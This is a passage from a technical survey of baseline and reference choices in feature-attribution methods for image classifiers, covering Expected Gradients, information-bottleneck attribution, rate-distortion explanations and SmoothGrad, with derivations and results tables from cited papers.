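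The first term is zero for any pixel whose value equals the mean, just as with a uniform baseline. The second term depends on whether the gradient changes with the reference's value at that pixel. For $f(x) = x^2$, $g_i$ is −1 from the black reference and +1 from the white one, so the covariance is 1 and the score is −1. For a linear function, the gradient is constant, so the second term is zero.

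Image classifiers aren't linear, but the value of a single reference pixel may be only weakly related to the gradient. If so, the first term would dominate. Consistent with this, when Shih and colleagues replaced the weights of a handwritten-digit classifier with random numbers, layer by layer, the Expected Gradients maps still roughly showed the shape of the digit. The factor $x_i - m_i$ would produce such an outline regardless of what the network had learned. So the objection is wrong as a general claim but may still describe much of what people see in these maps.

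### Which images to include

The usual choice is the whole training set. In *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines*, Sturmfels and colleagues justify it with the standard supervised learning assumption that training images and new images come from the same distribution. If we don't know a pixel's value, that distribution describes what it might have been. The scores then explain why the logit is higher or lower than for a typical image.

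What counts as typical depends on the mix of classes. The scores for the full set are an average of the scores for each class of references, weighted by each class's share of the set. If a training set has 1,000 equally common classes, other goldfish make up only 0.1% of the references for a goldfish. With two equally common classes, half the references belong to the same class as the image, so the scores partly explain why it differs from others in its class. For example, if the "tumour" logit averages 5 on tumour images and −5 on healthy ones, and is 5 on the image being explained, the scores add up to 5 against the full set but 10 against healthy images alone.

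Restricting the references to one class therefore suits a question such as "why this class and not that one?". Shih and colleagues tested this with a modified version of Expected Gradients that draws references only from the alternative class. They used BAM, a dataset made by pasting objects onto background scenes, and treated each object-scene pair as a class. When two classes share either the object or the scene, the attributions should fall on the part that differs. The table gives the average size of the attributions in the area the classes share, divided by the average size in the area where they differ, so lower values are better.

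| Reference used with IG | Only the object differs | Only the scene differs |
|---|---|---|
| All zeros | 0.711 | 2.440 |
| Nearest training image of the other class | 0.850 | 1.254 |
| Random training images of the other class | 0.610 | 1.074 |
| GANMEX baseline | 0.459 | 1.027 |

Random images from the other class did much better than zeros, especially when the scene differed. Even so, every number in the last column is above 1, so the scores were larger on the shared object than on the scene that set the classes apart. The table has no row for references from all classes, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from restricting the class and how much from using photographs at all.

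Medical images provide a natural contrast. *Contrastive Integrated Gradients* (Vu, Vo and colleagues, 2025) explains classifiers that detect cancer or identify its type in tissue slides. The slides are so large that software first cuts them into patches. A pre-trained network turns each patch into an embedding, a list of numbers that summarises it, and the classifier combines the embeddings into one prediction for the slide. Each score therefore applies to a patch instead of a pixel.

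To explain why a slide was classified as tumour rather than healthy, Vu and colleagues take the references from 30 non-tumour slides, with an equal number of patches from each. When the classes are types of cancer, they use slides of another type. The alternatives they considered were an embedding of all zeros, which could have some unintended meaning for the classifier, the average embedding, which tends to favour the most common class, and random patches, which may come from the same class as the slide.

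Their method also changes the quantity to be explained. IG divides up the change in a logit, whereas Contrastive Integrated Gradients divides up the squared distance between the logits on the image and on the reference,

$$\lVert f(x) - f(x') \rVert^2,$$

where $f$ now stands for all the logits together. With a single logit, the gradient of this quantity at a point $z$ on the path is $2\,(f(z) - f(x'))$ times the ordinary gradient. Points where the logit has moved far from its value on the reference therefore count for more, and points near the reference count for almost nothing.

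To test the scores, Vu and colleagues started with patches from slides of the opposite class and swapped in patches from the explained slide, highest score first. If the attribution is good, the classifier should reach the correct label quickly. The numbers below are areas under the accuracy curve, where higher is better. CLAM is a widely used slide classifier, and the simple classifier has three fully connected layers.

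| Slides and classifier | Plain gradient | IG | Expected Gradients | Contrastive IG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer in lymph nodes, CLAM | 0.893 | 0.891 | 0.891 | 0.950 |
| Breast cancer in lymph nodes, simple classifier | 0.961 | 0.962 | 0.962 | 0.965 |
| Squamous lung cancer, CLAM | 0.396 | 0.396 | 0.395 | 0.603 |
| Squamous lung cancer, simple classifier | 0.676 | 0.672 | 0.672 | 0.759 |

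Contrastive Integrated Gradients did best in all four rows, though another variant of IG beat it on a second type of lung cancer with the simple classifier. But we can learn little from these results about the choice of reference, because all the IG-based methods used the same references for each slide. The gains come from the squared distance. The plain gradient uses no reference and did as well as ordinary IG. The test also starts from patches of the opposite class, so it would probably favour such references even if the experiment had varied them.

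The main reason to use a contrasting class is therefore that it fits the question being asked. *FRInGe* cites a similar use in particle physics, where averaging over background events gave more meaningful attributions than an all-zero reference.

### How many references are enough

Expected Gradients is an average of random draws. If one draw has standard deviation $s$ for a given pixel, the average of $k$ independent draws has a standard error of $s/\sqrt{k}$, so halving the error takes four times as many draws.

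In the one-pixel example with $f(x) = x^2$, a single draw gives $-2(1-\alpha)$, which ranges from −2 to 0 with a standard deviation of 0.58. With 200 draws the standard error is 0.04, small compared with the true score of −1. With $f(x) = x$, each draw gives +1 or −1 and the true score is zero. The standard error after 200 draws is 0.07, so pixels like this show up as speckles in a heat map.

Erion and colleagues checked convergence on an artificial table of 1,000 rows and 60 columns. They computed attributions using all 1,000 rows as references, treated these as correct, and found that 100 to 200 references came close to them. They then used 200 draws for ImageNet and 100 for the small images in MNIST and CIFAR-10. Sturmfels and colleagues used 500 for ImageNet. The convergence check doesn't show whether 200 draws are enough for photographs, which have thousands of times as many inputs as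 the table and vary in more complicated ways.

Sturmfels and colleagues also found that, for the same number of samples, the sum of the scores approached its target more slowly with Expected Gradients than with IG. This is expected, since IG spaces its points evenly along one line, while Expected Gradients draws both the line and the point at random.

Checking the sum of the scores can also be misleading. Averaging full IG over five references gives scores that sum almost exactly to $f(x)$ minus the mean output on those five references, even if they are unrepresentative. Comparing the sum with $f(x)$ minus the mean output over a much larger set helps, but errors in individual pixels can still cancel out. A more direct check is to repeat the calculation with fresh references and see how much the heat map changes.

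Extra draws can't make up for a small set of images. If a class has only 50 training images, thousands of draws will give precise scores relative to those 50, but another 50 images of the same class might give different scores. In Vu and colleagues' design, the sample size that matters is probably the number of slides, which is 30, because patches from the same slide tend to be alike.

Erion and colleagues designed Expected Gradients partly for training networks, and in that setting they use a single draw per image. During training, they penalise undesirable attributions, such as very different scores for neighbouring pixels. One draw makes a very noisy heat map, but the noise averages out over many thousands of training steps. Each step needs only one extra gradient, whereas IG would need 20 to 300.

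### Blends along the way

Even when the references are real photographs, the classifier still receives some inputs that aren't. Halfway along the line from a fire engine to a goldfish, every pixel is the average of the two, and the image looks like a double exposure. With a black baseline, the intermediate images are at least dimmed copies of the goldfish. Random Baseline Shapley has a similar problem because it builds images with some pixels from one photograph and the rest from another.

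Sturmfels and colleagues acknowledge that these interpolated images lie outside the training distribution, unless one makes the strange assumption that a blend of two photographs is always a plausible photograph. Since $\alpha$ is uniform, each photograph contributes at least a tenth of the blend in 80% of the draws in Expected Gradients. The total of the scores depends only on the classifier's outputs on the real photographs at the two ends, but how that total is divided among the pixels depends on gradients computed almost entirely at blends.

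## Noise with the mean and variance of the data

Averaging over training photographs requires access to them, and a few hundred draws are a small sample. A simpler reference keeps only the mean and variance of each pixel in each colour channel and generates random noise from them. This is called **moment matching** because the mean and variance are the first two "moments" of a distribution. The noise looks like television static, but its brightness and variation roughly match those of the photographs.

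### One Gaussian per pixel and colour channel

Let $m_i$ and $\sigma_i^2$ be the mean and variance of the $i$-th pixel value over the training images. The reference draws each value independently from a Gaussian, the familiar bell curve, with the same mean and variance:

$$R_i \sim \mathcal{N}(m_i, \sigma_i^2).$$

For a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, this requires 150,528 means and as many variances. Macdonald, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) estimated the reference for their explanations from the training data in this way in *A Rate-Distortion Framework for Explaining Neural Network Decisions*.

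A cruder version uses one mean and one standard deviation per colour channel, the same at every position. It takes almost no work to set up, because the usual preprocessing already subtracts each channel's mean and divides by its standard deviation. Each channel then has a mean of about 0 and a variance of about 1 over the training set, so the matching noise is $\mathcal{N}(0,1)$ everywhere. *Attribution via Distributional Paths for Information Revelation* (Murphy and Shrestha, 2026) uses this noise as the start of a path towards the explained image.

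This noise is centred on the mean-colour baseline, but it also has the variance of the data, which a single baseline leaves out. In the earlier one-pixel example with $f(x) = x^2$, the mean and variance were the only properties of the references that affected the score, so noise that matches both gives exactly the same score as the real images.

For most other functions the match is only approximate. Suppose the pixel is black (−1) or white (+1) with equal probability, so its mean is 0 and its variance is 1. An output of $x^4$ then averages 1 over the real pixels but 3 over $\mathcal{N}(0,1)$. A mid-grey pixel with value 0 therefore scores −1 against the real pixels and −3 against the noise.

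### Why the noise is Gaussian

Many distributions have a given mean and variance. One reason to choose the Gaussian is that it has the largest entropy of them all. For a continuous quantity with density $p$, the entropy is

$$h(p) = -\int p(x)\,\log p(x)\,dx,$$

and for a Gaussian it equals $\tfrac12\log(2\pi e\sigma^2)$. With a variance of 1 that is 2.05 bits, compared with 1.79 bits for a uniform distribution of the same variance. In this sense the Gaussian assumes as little as possible beyond the two numbers.

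The other reason is that it is the closest Gaussian to the data. "Closest" here refers to the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the data distribution $p$ to an approximation $q$,

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \int p(x)\,\log\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\,dx.$$

It is zero when the two are identical and positive otherwise. Let $p$ have mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, and let $q$ be a Gaussian with mean $m$ and variance $s^2$. Then

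$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = -h(p) + \tfrac12\log(2\pi s^2) + \frac{\sigma^2 + (\mu - m)^2}{2s^2}.$$

The first term doesn't depend on $q$. The last term is smallest when $m = \mu$, and setting the derivative with respect to $s^2$ to zero then gives $s^2 = \sigma^2$. With these values the divergence is $\tfrac12\log(2\pi e\sigma^2) - h(p)$. Since a divergence can't be negative, $h(p)$ can't exceed the entropy of the Gaussian, which also proves the claim about entropy.

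$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)$ penalises an approximation that gives little probability to values that do occur, so the best Gaussian spreads out to cover them. The reverse, $\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)$, penalises probability on values that don't occur. Every Gaussian extends beyond the minimum and maximum pixel values, so this divergence is always infinite. *Lightweight Probabilistic Deep Networks* (Gast and Roth, 2018) points out that methods that use the reverse direction also tend to fit only one peak of a distribution that has several.

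The fitted noise is closer to the distribution of photographs than any other independent Gaussian, but it may still be far from it. It has the largest entropy given the means and variances, but also fixing the range of the pixels, or how they vary together, would give a different maximum-entropy distribution. Murphy and Shrestha accordingly call their starting noise a state of maximum uncertainty only "under the factorized approximation", which treats every pixel separately.

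High entropy in the pixels also does not imply high entropy in the output, which Tan's baseline maximises. For example, the network trained on vertical and horizontal bars made confident predictions on many noise images.

### What two numbers leave out

Gaussian noise includes impossible colours. With the standard ImageNet statistics, the red channel has a mean of 0.485 and a standard deviation of 0.229 on a scale from 0 to 1, so 0 is 2.1 standard deviations below the mean and 1 is 2.2 above it. About 3% of draws fall outside that range, with a similar or slightly higher share for green and blue. A noise image of 150,528 values therefore contains nearly 5,000 that no photograph could have. The network can still process them because its first layer only multiplies and adds.

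The problem is much worse when the data are skewed. In Tan's normalised handwritten digits, black is −0.42, so about 34% of draws from $\mathcal{N}(0,1)$ are darker than black. Most pixels in these images are exactly black and a minority are close to white, while the noise is largely greys that rarely occur in the data.

Using the same Gaussian at every position also discards the layout of the images. The corners of handwritten digit images are nearly always black. A separate fit for each position would keep them dark, but the shared Gaussian fills them with noise. The variance of a whole channel is the average of the variances at each position plus the variance of the means across positions. So if skies make the top of most photographs brighter than the bottom, the shared Gaussian turns this regular difference into extra random variation at every position.

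Fitting each position separately preserves the layout but can bring back a blind spot. If a corner pixel is black in every training image, its variance is zero and the reference is always black there, so a black corner can never receive any score. Both versions draw every value independently, so neither preserves the similarity between neighbouring pixels.

### Measuring information in bits

*Restricting the Flow* (Schulz, Sixt and colleagues, 2020) applies matched noise inside the network. Its method, information-bottleneck attribution (IBA), replaces as much of the network's intermediate activations with noise as possible while keeping the class probable. It then scores each region by how much information remains.

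The noise enters at a feature map, the output of one of the network's intermediate layers. A feature map is a grid, usually coarser than the image, with many channels. Each number measures roughly how strongly a certain pattern appears at a certain place. If $R$ is one such number, with mean $\mu_R$ and variance $\sigma_R^2$ over a sample of images, IBA replaces it with the mixture

$$Z = \lambda R + (1-\lambda)\,\epsilon, \qquad \epsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(\mu_R, \sigma_R^2).$$

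Every number in the feature map has its own $\lambda$ between 0 and 1. At $\lambda = 1$ the original value passes unchanged, and at $\lambda = 0$ only noise remains. The rest of the network then runs on $Z$ with its weights unchanged.

Schulz and colleagues match the noise to the feature map because the later layers have only learned to process values of a certain size. But the match is exact only when noise replaces the value completely. With a fixed $\lambda$ of 1/2, the mixture has half the original variance, since $\lambda^2 + (1-\lambda)^2 = 1/2$. Schulz and colleagues add that the statistics can also differ because $\lambda$ depends on the image and so varies with $R$.

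To find the values of $\lambda$ for one image, IBA minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}} + \beta\,\mathcal{L}_I.$$

The first term, the cross-entropy, is minus the logarithm of the probability of the class to be explained. The second measures the information that passes through, and $\beta$ sets how heavily it counts. For each number in the feature map, the information is the divergence from the distribution of $Z$, given the actual value $r$, to pure noise. Both are Gaussian, so there is a formula for it:

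$$\mathrm{KL} = -\ln(1-\lambda) + \frac12\left[(1-\lambda)^2 + \lambda^2\,\frac{(r-\mu_R)^2}{\sigma_R^2} - 1\right].$$

Dividing by $\ln 2$ converts the result to bits.

| $\lambda$ | Bits if the value equals the mean | Bits if it is two standard deviations away |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.46 | 1.18 |
| 0.9 | 2.61 | 4.95 |

The second column shows an advantage over IG with a mean baseline, which always gives zero to a value that equals the mean. IBA can still give such a value a nonzero score, because noise would have hidden the fact that it was average. The last column shows that unusual values score higher for the same $\lambda$. Sarpong and Commey describe the attribution as the scale of the noise at each location, but it also depends on the value itself.

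IBA starts with $\lambda$ at about 0.993 everywhere and takes ten gradient steps, averaging over ten noise samples at each step, for a total of 100 network runs per image. It then adds up the bits over the channels at each position and enlarges the resulting grid to the size of the image to produce the heat map. Schulz and colleagues also blur $\lambda$ slightly during fitting, because otherwise a grid pattern appears wherever later layers skip positions. In another version of IBA, a second network, trained in advance, predicts $\lambda$ without any fitting.

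### What the bits mean

The sum of the bits overestimates the true information, known as the mutual information $I[R, Z]$. Let $P(Z)$ be the actual distribution of the mixture over all images, and let $Q(Z)$ be the independent Gaussian noise that stands in for it. Then, averaged over images,

$$\mathcal{L}_I = I[R, Z] + \mathrm{KL}\big(P(Z)\,\|\,Q(Z)\big).$$

The last term can't be negative, so $\mathcal{L}_I$ is an upper bound. Schulz and colleagues conclude that if a region scores zero bits, the classifier doesn't need it for its prediction. *Inserting Information Bottlenecks for Attribution in Transformers* (2020), which applies IBA to text, also accepts the false assumption of independence because it can only raise the estimate. A score of zero therefore still means no information, but the overestimate could differ between regions and change their ranking.

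Schulz and colleagues concede that the network might use a region with zero bits when nobody adds noise. Such a region might even have lowered the logit, because replacing evidence against the class with noise improves both terms of the objective. On ResNet-50, a standard ImageNet classifier, accuracy rose from 76.0% to 98.4% once they had fitted the noise, because the fitting used the correct label and the noise removed evidence for other classes. Unlike IG scores, the bits have no sign and don't add up to a change in the logit.

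Schulz and colleagues present bits as an absolute scale for comparing results across images and models, but the number of bits depends on $\beta$. When they made $\beta$ ten times larger, the average information per value in ResNet-50 fell from 0.248 to 0.098, while accuracy stayed above 98%. Both settings preserve the prediction, and the method has no criterion for choosing between them. Comparisons therefore make sense only with the same $\beta$ and a comparable layer.

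The 2020 experiments compared IBA with other methods on ResNet-50 and an older classifier, VGG-16. In one test, Schulz and colleagues replaced square tiles of the image with a constant value, once starting with the highest-scoring tiles and once with the lowest-scoring, and measured the area between the two curves of the classifier's output. In the other, they used the rectangles that ImageNet provides around objects. For a rectangle of $n$ pixels, they calculated the share of the $n$ highest-scoring pixels that fell inside it. Higher values are better in both tests.

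| Method | Tiles, ResNet-50 | Tiles, VGG-16 | Rectangle, ResNet-50 | Rectangle, VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.167 | 0.167 |
| IG | 0.401 | 0.420 | 0.372 | 0.396 |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 0.565 | 0.555 | 0.468 | 0.419 |
| IBA | 0.572 | 0.582 | 0.620 | 0.593 |

Guided Grad-CAM, which combines gradients with the activity of a late layer, came close to IBA on the tile test and slightly beat it on ResNet-50 with larger tiles. Schulz and colleagues had tuned IBA on the tile test, which gave it some advantage. IBA's lead on the rectangle test is much larger, but that test measures whether the scores fall on the object, and a classifier may be using the background. None of these comparisons varied the noise, so they don't show whether matched noise works better than any other kind.

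The Gaussian assumption seems to hold better in some layers than in others. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information*, moved the noise step by step towards the input of VGG-16. As they did, the heat map for a photograph of a broom gradually lost the broom, and the information spread evenly over the picture. They attribute this to the Gaussian fitting early layers badly, which causes the information to be overestimated more there than in later ones.

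Their solution first runs IBA at a deep layer, then searches for pixel noise that has the same effect at that layer. This gives sharper maps but took 24 seconds per image on their graphics card. *Pixel-Level Explanation of Multiple Instance Learning Models in Biomedical Single Cell Images* (2023) repeats the advice to use the deepest layer but reports that earlier layers seemed to work better for its models, which classify a set of cell images together.

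### Keeping a few pixels and randomising the rest

The rate-distortion method of Macdonald and colleagues looks for the smallest set of pixels that nearly fixes the output. Suppose we keep the pixels in a set $S$ and fill in the others from the reference, as in the definition of $v(S)$. The **distortion** is half the expected squared change in the output:

$$D(S) = \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\big(f(x) - f(x_S, R_{\bar S})\big)^2\Big] = \tfrac12\big(f(x) - v(S)\big)^2 + \tfrac12\,\mathrm{Var}\big[f(x_S, R_{\bar S})\big].$$

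The name comes from data compression, where the "rate" is the length of the compressed file and the "distortion" is the error after decompression. Here the rate is the number of pixels kept.

Shapley values depend only on $v(S)$, while the distortion also has a variance term, so the two can give very different explanations. For the toy classifier $x_1x_2$, the image $(1,1)$, and a reference that draws each pixel independently from $\mathcal{N}(1,1)$, the average output is 1 whichever pixels we keep, so both Shapley values are zero. But the distortion is 1.5 with no pixel kept, 0.5 with either one kept, and 0 with both, which shows that the output depends on both pixels even though it equals the average.

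Finding the smallest set is hard. Macdonald and colleagues prove that, unless P = NP (which most computer scientists doubt), no efficient algorithm can guarantee a set within a factor of $d^{1-\alpha}$ of the smallest size, for any $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. Keeping all $d$ pixels, which is useless as an answer, is already within a factor of $d$. The result covers the worst case and may not describe trained classifiers, but it explains why Macdonald and colleagues settle for an approximation.

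Instead of keeping or discarding each pixel, they give it a score $s_i$ between 0 and 1 and mix it with noise, as IBA later did with feature maps:

$$y_i = s_i x_i + (1-s_i)R_i.$$

Gradient descent then minimises $D(s) + \gamma\sum_i s_i$, where a larger $\gamma$ favours fewer pixels. The values $s_i$ form the heat map.

Like the bits in IBA, these scores have no sign and don't add up to the output. If an image shows two goldfish and one is enough for the classifier, both methods may give the other a low score. Removing evidence against the class lowers the cross-entropy in IBA. In the rate-distortion method, removing it raises the output, which the distortion penalizes as much as a fall, so pixels that lower the "goldfish" logit may score highly. The rate-distortion method also applies the same penalty weight $\gamma$ to every pixel, whereas IBA penalizes keeping unusual values more.

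### Refitting a Gaussian after every layer

Each step of gradient descent needs the mean and variance of the classifier's output over the noise. Macdonald and colleagues approximated them in a single pass through the network with **assumed density filtering**, instead of running the network on many samples.

Assumed density filtering also relies on moment matching, but for a different purpose. Fitting Gaussian noise to the training images determines which images the explanation compares with. Assumed density filtering only approximates the average output over a chosen reference, and replacing it with enough random samples wouldn't change that reference. Gast and Roth, for example, used it to estimate how much uncertainty small input errors cause in a prediction. Their input noise was centered on the image itself and did not depend on the training data.

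The procedure starts from a mean and variance for each pixel, which for the mixture above are $s_i x_i + (1-s_i)m_i$ and $(1-s_i)^2\sigma_i^2$. At each layer, it treats the inputs as independent Gaussians, computes the mean and variance of the outputs, and replaces the true output distribution with a Gaussian with that mean and variance. By the earlier result, this is the closest Gaussian as measured by $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)$.

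A linear layer multiplies its inputs by weights $W_{ji}$ and adds a constant $b_j$. If the inputs have means $\mu_i$ and variances $v_i$, the outputs have

$$\mu'_j = \sum_i W_{ji}\,\mu_i + b_j, \qquad v'_j = \sum_i W_{ji}^2\,v_i.$$

The rule for the variance is exact only if the inputs are uncorrelated, which they generally aren't after the first layer.

Most image networks follow each linear layer with a ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. Let $\Phi$ and $\varphi$ be the cumulative distribution function and the density of the standard Gaussian, and let $\sigma = \sqrt{v}$. Then

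$$\mu' = \mu\,\Phi(\mu/\sigma) + \sigma\,\varphi(\mu/\sigma),$$

$$v' = (\mu^2 + v)\,\Phi(\mu/\sigma) + \mu\sigma\,\varphi(\mu/\sigma) - \mu'^2.$$

(Gast and Roth print $\mu + v$ in the second formula, where $\mu^2 + v$ is correct.)

For an input drawn from $\mathcal{N}(0,1)$, the ReLU output has mean $\varphi(0) = 0.399$ and variance $0.5 - 0.399^2 = 0.341$. The mean output is positive even though the mean input is zero. This is why a classifier's output on the mean image generally differs from its mean output on noise centred on that image.

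These two moments are exact, but the Gaussian that replaces the output only approximates its distribution. Half of the true values are exactly zero and none are negative, while about a quarter of $\mathcal{N}(0.399, 0.341)$ lies below zero. A second ReLU applied straight after the first should change nothing, yet the formula raises the mean from 0.399 to 0.485, an error of 21%. Real networks usually have a linear layer between ReLUs, and its sums of many values tend to look more Gaussian. The error is therefore probably smaller, but it can build up over many layers.

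*A Complete Characterisation of ReLU-Invariant Distributions* (2021) explains that an exact method would need a family of distributions that every layer preserves. A Gaussian distribution stays Gaussian after a linear layer, but not after a ReLU.

Macdonald and colleagues also tried to keep some of the correlations. They described the training images by 30 patterns of joint variation and passed these through the network. No exact formula is known for the covariances after a ReLU, so they multiplied each pattern by $\Phi(\mu/\sigma)$. For an input distributed as $\mathcal{N}(0,1)$, this gives a variance of 0.25 instead of the exact 0.341, so keeping some correlations makes the individual variances less accurate.

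### Results and later versions

Macdonald and colleagues tested their method in 2019 on handwritten digits and on STL-10, a set of small colour photographs. For the photographs, they used a VGG-16 network but replaced its max-pooling layers, which keep the largest value in each small area, with layers that take the average. Averaging is linear, so the simple rules apply, but they had to retrain the network, and their explanations are of this modified version.

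The test started from random images, restored the pixels in order of score, and measured how fast the distortion fell. The results were averages over 50 test images from each dataset. On the digits, the rate-distortion method reduced the distortion fastest of the methods compared. On the photographs, it led only while few pixels had been restored, and other methods did better later. The test favours the rate-distortion method because it approximates the quantity that the method minimises. The two versions of the noise gave similar maps for the digits. On a photograph of a dog, the version with correlations highlighted finer details of the face, but a single example can't show whether the classifier used them.

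Later work on the rate-distortion method dropped assumed density filtering. In *A Rate-Distortion Framework for Explaining Black-box Model Decisions*, Kolek, Nguyen and colleagues (2021) estimate the distortion by averaging over random samples, which works for any differentiable model and needs no layer-specific rules. They also consider measuring the change in the class probability instead of the logit. If the noise raises every logit by the same amount, the prediction stays the same, but the distortion measured by the squared change in one logit is still positive.

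Kolek and colleagues also classify Gaussian noise, constant colours and blurring as out-of-distribution replacements. A classifier's response to such images may be poor evidence of how it treats real ones, so they recommend filling in the missing parts with a generative model. *An Explainable Attention Model for Cervical Precancer Risk Classification using Colposcopic Images* (2024) applies the general objective to a classifier that separates high-risk from low-risk images of the cervix.

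*Explaining COVID-19 and Thoracic Pathology Model Predictions by Identifying Informative Input Features* (2021) also applies IBA to chest X-rays, and *Extending Information Bottleneck Attribution to Video Sequences* (2025) applies it to video. *Visual Explanations of Image-Text Representations via Multi-Modal Information Bottleneck Attribution* (2023) adapts it to models such as CLIP, which match images with captions, and uses the caption in place of a class label.

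Huang, Liu and Jiao (2026), in *TIB*, apply the same mixing formula to the features of such models, but replace the matched noise with noise that has a mean of zero and a standard deviation predicted separately for each image. The predicted standard deviation reflects how reliably the caption describes the image, rather than how much each feature varies in the data.

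## References centred on the image being explained

Training photographs and matched noise represent a whole dataset, so the scores they give explain how an image differs from a typical one. A user may instead want to know how the classifier behaves around one image. *On Locality of Local Explanation Models* (Ghalebikesabi, Ter-Minassian and colleagues, 2021) shows that a feature's score can change sign when the reference is limited to similar inputs. In a model that predicts daily bike rentals, temperature on one hot day had a positive Shapley value compared with all days but a negative one compared with similar days. The correlation between temperature and rentals also changes sign, though only weakly, from +0.47 over all days to −0.08 over days about as hot as this one.

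They also give a toy model with two inputs that outputs $2x_2^2$ if $x_1$ is positive and $-x_2^2$ otherwise. When $x_2 = 2$ and both reference inputs are drawn from $\mathcal{N}(0,1)$, the Shapley value of $x_1$ is 3.75 for every positive $x_1$. However, a small change in $x_1$ could switch the output from 8 to −4 when $x_1 = 0.1$ but not when $x_1 = 3$.

### What small noise leaves to explain

The simplest nearby reference is the image plus a little Gaussian noise,

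$$x' = x + \sigma\varepsilon,$$

where each $\varepsilon_i$ is an independent draw from $\mathcal{N}(0,1)$ and $\sigma$ sets the width. As $\sigma$ shrinks, the distribution concentrates on the image. It may seem that IG averaged over such baselines should then approach some local measure of importance, such as the gradient. In fact the gradient cancels out.

To see why, write the points on the line as $x + t\sigma\varepsilon$, with $t = 1$ at the baseline and $t = 0$ at the image. Pixel $i$ travels a distance of $x_i - x'_i = -\sigma\varepsilon_i$, so

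$$\mathrm{IG}_i = -\sigma\varepsilon_i\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}(x + t\sigma\varepsilon)\,dt.$$

If $f$ is smooth and $\sigma$ is small, the gradient changes almost linearly along the line. Expanding it around $x$ and integrating over $t$ gives

$$\mathrm{IG}_i \approx -\sigma\varepsilon_i\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i} - \frac{\sigma^2}{2}\sum_j \varepsilon_i\varepsilon_j\,\frac{\partial^2 f}{\partial x_i\,\partial x_j},$$

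with all derivatives taken at $x$. Now average over the noise. The mean of $\varepsilon_i$ is 0, which removes the first term. The mean of $\varepsilon_i\varepsilon_j$ is 0 for two different pixels and 1 when $i = j$, so only one term of the sum survives:

$$\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{IG}_i] \approx -\frac{\sigma^2}{2}\,\frac{\partial^2 f}{\partial x_i^2}.$$

By completeness, the scores add up to $f(x) - \mathbb{E}[f(x + \sigma\varepsilon)]$, the output on the image minus its local average.

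The score therefore measures curvature. It is positive if the logit curves downwards as the pixel changes, as at a peak, and negative if it curves upwards. For $f(x) = x^2$ the score is exactly $-\sigma^2$ at every $x$, although the gradient is 0 at $x = 0$ and 6 at $x = 3$. For the toy classifier $x_1x_2$ at $(1,1)$, both scores are zero at any width. IG splits the interaction equally between the two pixels, but the interaction is positive as often as it is negative, so it averages to zero.

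To remove the colour bias of fixed baselines, Deng and colleagues recommend drawing baselines from zero-mean noise of small variance around the image. This works because the typical size of $x_i - x'_i$ is then the same for every pixel. But the differences also have a mean of zero, so averaging over many baselines cancels the gradient too.

ReLU networks are piecewise linear, meaning that the space of images divides into regions where the logit is a linear function of the pixels. The second derivative is zero inside each region and doesn't exist at the boundaries. If the noise is too small to leave the region around $x$, every score averages to zero, however strongly the logit depends on the pixel. For a single ReLU, $f(x) = \max(0, x)$, the average score at $x = 1$ is practically zero for $\sigma = 0.1$, −0.004 for $\sigma = 0.5$ and −0.083 for $\sigma = 1$, when the noise often pushes the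 input past the kink at zero. At the kink, the average score is $-0.40\sigma$, which shrinks in proportion to $\sigma$ instead of $\sigma^2$.

In practice, the average uses a limited number of draws, so the gradient doesn't cancel completely. For $f(x) = x^2$ at $x = 1$ with $\sigma = 0.1$, the true score is −0.01, but a single draw has a standard deviation of about 0.2. The standard error falls to the size of the score after 400 draws and to a tenth of that after 40,000. Using each noise pattern twice, once with its sign reversed, cancels the first-order term exactly and avoids most of this error.

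Goh, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2020) introduced SmoothTaylor, a relative of IG, in *Understanding Integrated Gradients with SmoothTaylor for Deep Neural Network Attribution*. They draw points $z = x + \sigma\varepsilon$ and average $(x_i - z_i)\,\partial f/\partial x_i$, taking the gradient only at $z$ rather than along a line. They describe the result as loosely satisfying completeness. But for a smooth function and small $\sigma$, the average is about $-\sigma^2\,\partial^2 f/\partial x_i^2$, which is twice the IG score for the same references, so the attributions sum to twice what completeness requires.

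Goh and colleagues used 100 to 200 draws and ranked regions by absolute value. With so few draws, the leftover first-order term may well be larger than the curvature. The leftover term's typical size is proportional to the gradient's, so their maps may largely show gradient magnitudes multiplied by random numbers.

### Averaging gradients

SmoothGrad also adds Gaussian noise to the image, but for a different purpose. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, wanted to clean up gradient maps, which tend to be speckled. They suspected that the gradient fluctuates over very small distances. To check, they moved an image along a line so short that its two ends looked identical to a person. The network classified every image on the line correctly, yet the partial derivatives for a single pixel changed considerably. Their remedy is to average the gradient over $n$ noisy copies:

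$$\mathrm{SG}_i = \frac1n\sum_{k=1}^n \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\big(x + \sigma\varepsilon^{(k)}\big).$$

They found that noise with a standard deviation of 10–20% of the image's range of pixel values worked well for Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier, and that using more than 50 copies made little visible difference. They judged the maps by eye, including those for a random sample of 200 images. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) applies the method to maps of how individual training images influence a prediction, but concedes that the speckles might reflect something the model has learned.

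With many copies, SmoothGrad converges to the gradient of a different function. Let $f_\sigma(x) = \mathbb{E}[f(x + \sigma\varepsilon)]$ be the smoothed classifier, whose output on an image is the average output on noisy copies of it. Since the derivative of an average is the average of the derivatives,

$$\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{SG}_i] = \frac{\partial f_\sigma}{\partial x_i}(x).$$

The noise in SmoothGrad determines which function is differentiated. It isn't a reference, because SmoothGrad never subtracts one output from another. SmoothGrad's scores measure change in the logit per unit of brightness and don't add up to a difference between outputs. They also lack the factor $x_i - x'_i$, so a pixel doesn't automatically score zero for having a particular colour. Sarpong and Commey accordingly list the reference, which determines what to compare the image with, separately from the perturbation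 distribution, which determines which neighbourhood counts as local.

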